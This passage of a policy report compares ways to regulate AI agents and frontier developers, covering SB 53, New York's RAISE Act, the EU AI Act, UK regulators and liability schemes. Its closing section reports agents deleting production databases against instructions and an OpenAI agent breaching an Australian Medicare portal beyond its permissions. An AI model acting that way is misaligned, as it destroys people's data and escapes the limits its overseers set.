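Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should target large developers instead of large models. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products depend on how the bank runs every day, and one failed process can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Many US financial rules therefore depend on features of the institution, such as its size.

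Several of their examples involve risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for dangerous behaviour. Or a developer might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with a good deal of it. Each model could pass a safety review on its own, even though the two are dangerous together.

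Regulating the firm also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, and it's unclear which of these changes should require new disclosures. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and again before any decision likely to create serious risk.

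Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such trigger to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology.

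A spending threshold also requires a definition of which spending counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the similar problem of separating the compute a company uses to improve its AI from the compute it uses for safety research or customers. They note that the simplest robust approach is to count all of it. Their more selective definition wrongly includes some harmless work in order to miss less of the work that matters. Such disputes are less important when the threshold is high, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research will exceed $1 billion under almost any definition.

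Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the firm should be the main trigger for rules on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. They accept that some rules on models and uses may also be justified, and they set aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

### California and New York

California's law uses both training compute and developer size to set duties. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer", which has different duties, is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

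| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report published with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Public framework for managing catastrophic risk | Not required | Must publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same |
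| Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | No regular report | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The accounting firm's payment agent will never cause harm on that scale, even if thousands of similar firms each lose a few thousand pounds a month. But the definition includes some things an agent might do without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack or a theft, if the damage is large enough.

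Under the revenue test, a laboratory with no products and $5 billion from investors could train a model above 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover that laboratory.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) notes. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like SB 53, the act uses training compute as its first test for coverage. The original defined large developers by the cost of their compute, but the amendment replaced this with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.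 The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

New York is stricter on timing and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. But its final law exempts academic research and doesn't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law was still not in force in early December 2026, and the New York State Senate's copy, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the advocacy group ARI in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

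### Federal licensing in practice

On 2 June 2026 the White House adopted a different trigger through an executive order that set up a voluntary review of very capable models before release. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a model that meets certain benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer works with the government and selected partners on security. The benchmarks are classified, so the public may never see them. An earlier draft gave the government access for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The order also states that it creates no licensing requirement.

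Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Developers may refuse a voluntary review, but few will if the government can take their best product off the market.

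The official description of covered models, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard moves with the frontier, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does, and it doesn't require counting operations. But companies can't tell in advance whether it applies to them, which makes it close to the opposite of a compute threshold in ease of administration. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner lists the models it covers among the open questions. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

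### What a 10^26 threshold misses

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that many used considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies usually keep such figures secret. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

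This probably means that SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company but not most of its 2026 models. If at least one model exceeds 10^26 training operations, Anthropic is a large frontier developer. But the law's release duties apply only to frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold needs no transparency report, and Anthropic can choose whether to include it in its published framework. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

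A competitor that earns $10 billion a year would have no duties under SB 53 if its best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. That is too little compute to make it a frontier developer, and revenue matters only for frontier developers. This is a poor result for a law meant to cover the most powerful models and the richest developers.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has acknowledged that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could, on its own, miss capable models, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. This weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure, because although the developer can measure it, a regulator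 working from public estimates would have put several models on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Thinking time and cheaper training

Developers can now improve a model's answers by giving it more computation when someone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to work through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks when it uses more computation before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Customers can also run dozens of small models side by side on different parts of a task. The training count includes none of this run-time computation, and Osogami's objections to counting run-time computation apply here too.

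Training is also getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over 15 months. By early 2028, any model dangerous enough to regulate now would have an equally dangerous successor trained with compute well below the threshold.

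As hardware gets cheaper, more models will exceed any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. That forecast may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute, as they did Anthropic's.

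A fixed threshold covers too much and too little at once, and updating it doesn't fully solve the problem. A legislature that wants to cover only the few leading developers has to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, while one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower it as training gets cheaper. SB 53 leans towards the first aim. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition applies to models "at the frontier". Anthropic's current proposal would lower the threshold.

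### Open-weight models from smaller firms

Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights (the model's parameters). Duties before release can still work, because the developer can test the model and decide not to publish it. After release, it can't watch how people use their copies or withdraw them after an incident. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic take Fable offline because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled, but the same order would achieve very little against a company that had already published its model's weights.

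A small firm that trains efficiently could also publish a strong model while staying below the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, "we do not have any very good answer" for the systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between countries. They suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Even then, they think the leading developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk would probably appear in their systems first.

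Authority tiers handle part of this problem well, because the accounting firm's agent has the same duties whether its model came from a huge company, a small one or an anonymous download. But the tiers work only for deployers who obey the law. A criminal who downloads a model to attack a hospital won't register the agent or buy insurance.

### Repairing the triggers

One reply to these failures is to test what models can do and attach duties to the results. This targets the danger itself, and it still covers dangerous models trained with little compute. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a dangerous ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to detect.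 Companies also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings extra duties, though this objection is weaker when a compute threshold or a spending trigger already makes testing compulsory.

Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it does not measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, including much of what makes them useful as agents, so it would share one of the main weaknesses of compute.

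A lower threshold combined with a test of company size looks more workable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. This would cover the company in the earlier example, with $10 billion in revenue and a model at 9 × 10^25, as well as a laboratory with no sales but a large research budget. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

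The investor David Sacks argued in October 2026 that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which uses the same 10^25 figure, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The compute threshold alone might do that as hardware gets cheaper, but the law's reach also depends on the company-size test. Under Anthropic's published figures, a startup would have to earn or spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year before the rules applied, and by then it could afford a compliance team. The dollar thresholds also need regular review. Anthropic had earlier suggested revenue of around $100 million as one possible cutoff in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

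Kaplan's disclosure weakens a trigger based only on research spending the least. A company that trains its models cheaply still pays for the researchers and experiments that made this possible, so its budget stays large even when its final training run is small. The same trigger works worst for a small firm that copies published methods. A legislature worried mainly about the leading companies should probably use spending rather than compute as the main test, and keep a low compute threshold to exclude firms whose large AI budgets go into something else. Neither measure does much about open-weight models from small developers, which seem to need a capability test before publication.

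### Developers, deployers and both at once

Most of this is compatible with authority tiers. As CSIS points out, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. Those duties mainly concern testing, security and disclosure, while an authority rule applies to whoever gives an agent its permissions. If the accounting firm used a model from a large frontier developer, the developer might have to send California a report on catastrophic risk, and the firm would still have to register its payment agent in its home jurisdiction.

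One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections does apply to deployers. They argue that users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and that rules on users make them answer technical questions that even experts find difficult. This is a good reason not to make the accounting firm assess its model's honesty. It is a weaker objection to asking the firm what its agent may pay and who approves the payments, because the firm chose those settings itself.

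The two kinds of rule overlap when a developer uses its own agents internally. An agent that writes the developer's code, changes its security settings or helps to train the next model has a great deal of authority, and no outside customer is involved. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of such use. Under the specimen rule, an agent that can change security settings would fall in Tier 3. A regulator would want both rules, because SB 53 covers the worst that could happen across the company and the specimen rule covers what one agent may do on a given day.

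Authority rules also depend on testing by developers. A cap on payments protects the accounting firm only if the agent can't get around it, and a sufficiently capable model might find a flaw in the software that enforces the cap. The developer can test for this, but a five-person firm can't. A law could require the developer to publish how often its model tried to exceed its permissions in testing and how often it succeeded. Deployers could use the results to decide how much authority to give the model.

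## The case for rules by use, and for relying on existing law

Duties based on authority or training compute depend little on who gets hurt. An exam-marking agent may run on a small model and need permission only to read scripts and enter grades that staff could change the next day. But a student could lose a university place because of a wrong grade and never learn that software made the mistake. Some critics would therefore set duties by what a system is used for. Others would add no tiers of duties, because consumer law, data protection law and the law of damages already apply to every product, and damages increase with the harm.

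### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* describes four levels of risk in the law. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry most of the duties. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be open about being AI, and the rest have few duties or none.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The entries are fairly narrow. Under education, the list includes software that scores exams but not software that helps teachers plan lessons.

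In most of these uses, an institution with power over people relies on the system, and those people can rarely refuse or check the result. The European Commission notes that nobody can easily find out why an AI system made a decision, so rejected job applicants may struggle to show that they were treated unfairly.

The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

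| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data, build in logging and human oversight, write technical documentation, confirm that the system meets the act's requirements, and register it | Assign competent staff to oversee it; public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess its effect on people's rights |
| During use | Monitor how it performs | Follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them |
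| When something goes wrong | Correct or withdraw it, and report serious incidents | Stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities |

Two provisions let an agent's authority and autonomy affect these duties. A listed system can avoid the high-risk category if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The act also requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that rejects loan applications on its own should therefore get closer supervision than one that drafts a recommendation, even though both are high-risk.

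### A general-purpose agent on a list of uses

The list covers systems according to their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This suits an exam-marking tool sold to schools. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European think tank, points out that use-based rules are harder to apply to general-purpose AI, which can work in many settings with different levels of risk.

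Suppose a company sells an office agent for drafting and scheduling, and a furniture shop's manager asks it to rank 60 applicants for a sales job. The shop has probably changed the agent's purpose to one on the list. If so, the act treats the shop as the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop must write technical documentation for software it didn't build. The original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly told customers not to turn the agent into a high-risk system.

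An agent can also end up performing a listed use that nobody chose. If the manager says only "fill the vacancy by Friday", the agent may decide to collect and rank CVs. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the act's division between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent does things its designers never considered. The shop could prevent the agent from ranking applicants by denying it access to the applications folder, which would use a limit on authority to enforce a rule about use.

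The list misses the accounting firm's payment agent for a different reason. It covers decisions about people much better than actions taken on their behalf. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas by itself, but adding a new area would require new legislation.

### China's sensitive sectors

China's Opinions of May 2026 likewise reserve their heaviest duties for sensitive sectors and key industries, and support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs expects a medical diagnosis assistant to need certification and audits, while an ordinary office agent may mainly need user authorisation, privacy protection, logs and company controls.

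The EU wrote its list into a statute, and most entries describe a purpose. China's Opinions leave regulators to define the sensitive sectors and the permitted uses within them. An agent that orders bed linen for a hospital is outside the EU's list but could fall into China's heavier tier until a regulator decides otherwise. The Chinese approach can adapt faster, though companies can't be as sure in advance which rules will apply.

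Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts think warnings of catastrophe from agents are sometimes overstated, because people can still impose compute quotas, credit ceilings and access permissions. These limits only help if someone sets them, and for everyday and office agents the Opinions leave that largely to the industry.

### Four UK regulators and one new agent

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Four of its regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will work together as use of these agents grows.

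The regulators then sent a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers on 16 November. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their demand that firms talk to them "early and openly" and their complaint that not every firm had done so.

The four regulators already enforce the main laws: consumer protection, data protection, financial regulation and online safety. One agent can fall under all of them. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the forum's example of a retail assistant that could concern all four regulators.

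Regulators' responses to Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in the UK on 24 November, show what these expectations mean in practice. The CMA (2026) said that the same consumer rules apply to agents as to any other product. A supplier must tell users what could happen if they give the agent more access or autonomy, and must make the controls easy to use. Its terms must match its advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA.

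The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) holds Meta responsible for complying with data protection law and requires that users and the wider public be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Agents that can arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for consumers may fall under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that a company can't avoid that regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

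The CMA's guidance also covers businesses that use agents to deal with customers. These businesses should have people regularly review how an agent handles prices, refunds and complaints, and correct it promptly when it breaks the rules, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

The regulators see little need for a new regime. The CMA thinks sweeping new rules may be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. Freshfields (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review found the current framework to be a strong foundation for finance that uses AI, and did not recommend AI-specific regulation.

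Meta's new terms are evidence for this view, since the CMA obtained them before launch and without a new statute. But the terms don't show whether Muse will cause fewer losses. The process also relied on Meta approaching the CMA, and the regulators' letter shows that some firms were less forthcoming. Loosemore also points out that the regulators mainly protect consumers, and that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

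The UK approach avoids a weakness in authority tiers. Muse's users choose its permissions, so under the definitions used here they are its deployers. Applied literally, the specimen rule would require a pensioner to register a shopping agent and pay for a yearly outside test. The UK regulators place the duties on Meta, which decides what permissions Muse offers and how it explains them. This is clearly better for consumer products, and an authority rule would need to do the same.

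Financial regulation already resembles an authority rule, because its requirements depend on what an agent does, whatever the size of the model. A firm may need no authorisation to offer an agent that explains how mortgages work, but may need it if the agent arranges a mortgage.

### Liability that follows control

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever harmed them, even without a contract. Under its main rule, negligence, they must show that they suffered harm, that a particular party caused it, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Under strict liability, they don't have to show a lack of care, so a chemical plant may have to pay for injuries from a leak even if it took every precaution.

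Damages don't have to be set in tiers, because they already rise with the loss. In the earlier invented example, having a bookkeeper approve the accounting firm's larger payments takes 100 minutes a month, which costs about £33, and saves more than £1,700. If the firm has to repay its clients' losses, it has good reason to add the approval step even if no regulator requires it.

Agents make such claims harder to prove. Interface notes that many companies may have contributed to an agent, that victims may not know an agent was involved, and that its behaviour is hard to predict. A claimant may therefore struggle to show who caused the harm or what care would have prevented it.

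Interface proposes assigning responsibility to whoever has control, as UK law does for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of the car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology.

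The brief sorts agents into five levels by the range of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and their access to outside tools. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user bears most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, liability starts to shift to developers and the companies that build the surrounding software. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers bear a larger share of the liability. The brief is not quite consistent about level 3, since another passage still treats the user as in charge at that level.

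Interface also uses the levels to suggest where strict liability might be appropriate. It thinks the risk is probably too low to justify strict liability at levels 1 to 3. At level 4, the answer depends on how well checks such as transaction approvals reduce the risk. Level 5 may justify strict liability because the agent has very open-ended access and people have few chances to intervene. Developers might then prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents with approval steps built in.

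The accounting firm's agent is hard to place because it does one narrow task, which suggests a low level, but nobody approves its payments, which suggests a high one. The comparison with cars also fails here, because a manufacturer decides how far a car can drive itself, while a deployer can often switch off an agent's approval step. If less control always meant less liability, the firm could switch off approvals and shift liability to a developer that knew nothing about the change. Interface recognises this danger and would keep some liability on people who choose to use very autonomous agents. A simpler rule would hold whoever removed the approval step responsible for the extra risk.

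There is little evidence yet on how well the car rules work. Interface noted in April 2025 that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads. The 2024 act requires official authorisation before a car can drive itself there, but agents have no equivalent approval that users could rely on.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps remain in existing liability law, "especially for AI model developers". Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle how those parties should divide the cost. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that trace an agent's actions, so that courts don't have to improvise after serious harm.

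*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who will pay. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) supports liability as a tool but proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

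The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. But it covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the accounting firm's clients recover a misdirected payment.

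### Capital and fees

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and there may be nobody to sue over some agents' actions, for example because the owner has died, hidden behind a shell company or released the agent on purpose. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, call an agent "untethered" when nobody can meaningfully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They ask whether such agents should have to hold their own money, as banks must hold capital, and they present this as a test of the idea, "not as a recommendation".

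The scheme they explore would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent registers and receives a cryptographic key that identifies it when it acts.
2. It must put up capital to register. Insurance could cover some of the risk, as it does for drivers.
3. Companies that sell computing power, and others that deal with agents, turn away unregistered ones. If they don't, they could be liable for what those agents do.
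4. When a registered agent causes harm, a court can take money from its capital to compensate the victims.

Cowen and Pearson do not specify how much capital to require, but they warn that a very high requirement would drive agents elsewhere. They also raise serious problems with the idea. An agent is essentially a short program that keeps calling a model, so the legal identity that loses the money may not be what made the decision. An agent could abandon that identity or use several, and it would need to earn or borrow money before it could register. They conclude that the requirement might make mostly well-behaved agents more careful but probably would not stop malicious ones.

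Broughel adds that the scheme can reach an agent only to the extent that the agent depends on lawful businesses. If fully untethered agents become common, most will be out of reach. He thinks the scheme is still worth having, as identity checks at banks are even though they miss some shell companies. He defends enforcement through banks and computing firms if the rules are set openly in law and target conduct that nobody defends. He contrasts this with Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders.

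Broughel suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, collected from computing firms and payment processors. He compares it to charging a penny per email, which would end spam without anyone having to identify it. Normal users would barely notice the fee, but it would make abuse on a huge scale too expensive.

He doesn't propose a rate, but at a penny per action, the accounting firm would pay £4 a month for its 400 payments, and someone whose agents sent ten million messages would pay £100,000. The firm would pay the same penny whether it sent £20 or £20,000. If the fee also applied to the search assistant's 300 million answers, it would cost £3 million a month, 50 times the estimated loss from those answers. A flat fee discourages very high volumes but is a poor guide to the harm from each action.

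### Permissions and unpaid losses

Supporters of authority tiers can object that the same use may involve very different permissions. As the CMA notes, people choose how much Muse can access and how much it can do without asking. One person may let it suggest groceries, while another lets it buy them with a saved card. The EU's list covers neither case. Consumer law requires Meta to explain the difference, but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards for the second person. The act's flexible oversight duty partly addresses this objection, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

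Cowen and Pearson also object that damages come too late. The threat of a lawsuit can make people more careful, but paying for a loss doesn't always repair it. Their example is an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again. A required approval step can stop the agent before it publishes them.

Liability also deters people only up to the value of what they own. If the accounting firm has £60,000 in assets and no insurance, and its agent can spend £400,000 of clients' money, a theft of the full amount would leave at least £340,000 that the firm could not repay. The firm therefore has too little reason to guard against such a theft, even if the law holds it fully responsible.

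Insurance is the usual remedy, but insurers are retreating from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). This is also a problem for authority tiers, because the specimen rule requires insurance for Tier 3 agents and would in effect ban them for any firm that couldn't buy cover.

The required capital could instead depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Cowen and Pearson quote the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan, who wants "financial backing calibrated to the scope of the agent's permitted activity" before an agent can make transactions. If the bank capped the accounting firm's unapproved payments at £5,000 a day, and the firm noticed any theft within three days, backing of £15,000 would cover the payments made in that time. Without the cap, the firm would need to cover all £400,000.

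## Does granted authority predict the harm agents do?

Capital, insurance and approval rules that depend on an agent's permissions are based on the assumption that agents with more permissions do more damage. Most of the reported damage from 2025 and 2026 fits this assumption, since it came from agents using access they had been given. But in two widely reported cases from 2026, the agents started with very little authority and went beyond it.

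### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the few figures on what agents do at work. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests from the model to use a tool) that customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the calls, so they had Claude, the company's own model, label each one. Claude judged from the surrounding text whether the agent had a safeguard, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

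By these labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of the actions.

That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, and it is a share of calls, not tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls per task would do something irreversible in 55% of its tasks. The true share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in a few kinds of work. Anthropic couldn't calculate that share because it had no reliable way to link calls from the same session.

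The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. When it labeled a call as having no human involvement, researchers found that it was nearly always right. Human involvement was also less common on highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

Claude's risk scores don't follow authority closely. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. The specimen rule would reverse that order, putting the trading agent in Tier 3 and the records agent in Tier 2. Some of the trades may have been simulations, which Anthropic couldn't tell apart from real ones.

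The sample covers one company's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. More importantly for tiers, Anthropic recorded what agents did but not what happened afterwards, so the data can't show whether agents with wider permissions caused more harm.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the source of the tool count that Surapani and colleagues cite, provides an independent comparison. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. He estimated their use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used the tool. By this estimate, tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most of these tools do things like editing files, which people can often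 undo. Stein also found that few other studies break agent use down this way.

Anthropic's figure for human involvement is probably out of date. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August, Anthropic replaced most prompts with an automated check for new sessions on several plans.

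### Damage with and without permission

In the larger group of incidents, the agent's permissions worked as configured. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The user had told the agent not to change anything, but its credentials still let it delete data. A programming agent also deleted 2.5 years of data and the backups during a server migration at the website DataTalks.Club, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

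Files on people's own computers are also at risk, because an agent there usually runs with all of its user's permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent.

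This 40% and Anthropic's 0.8% measure different things, because Anthropic counted all actions, while Zhong and colleagues counted failures bad enough for someone to write about. A label on a single call also can't show whether the user has a backup.

The case of PocketOS, a rental management platform, is harder to classify. On 24 April 2026 a programming agent deleted PocketOS's production database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Techzine reported that the agent had used a digital key that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Under the definitions used here, the agent had authority to delete everything, because no software outside the model would have blocked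 the deletion. An inspector who relied on the key's stated purpose would have put the agent in too low a tier.

In the smaller group, agents went beyond their permissions. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) says the agent accessed non-public files as well as public ones. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

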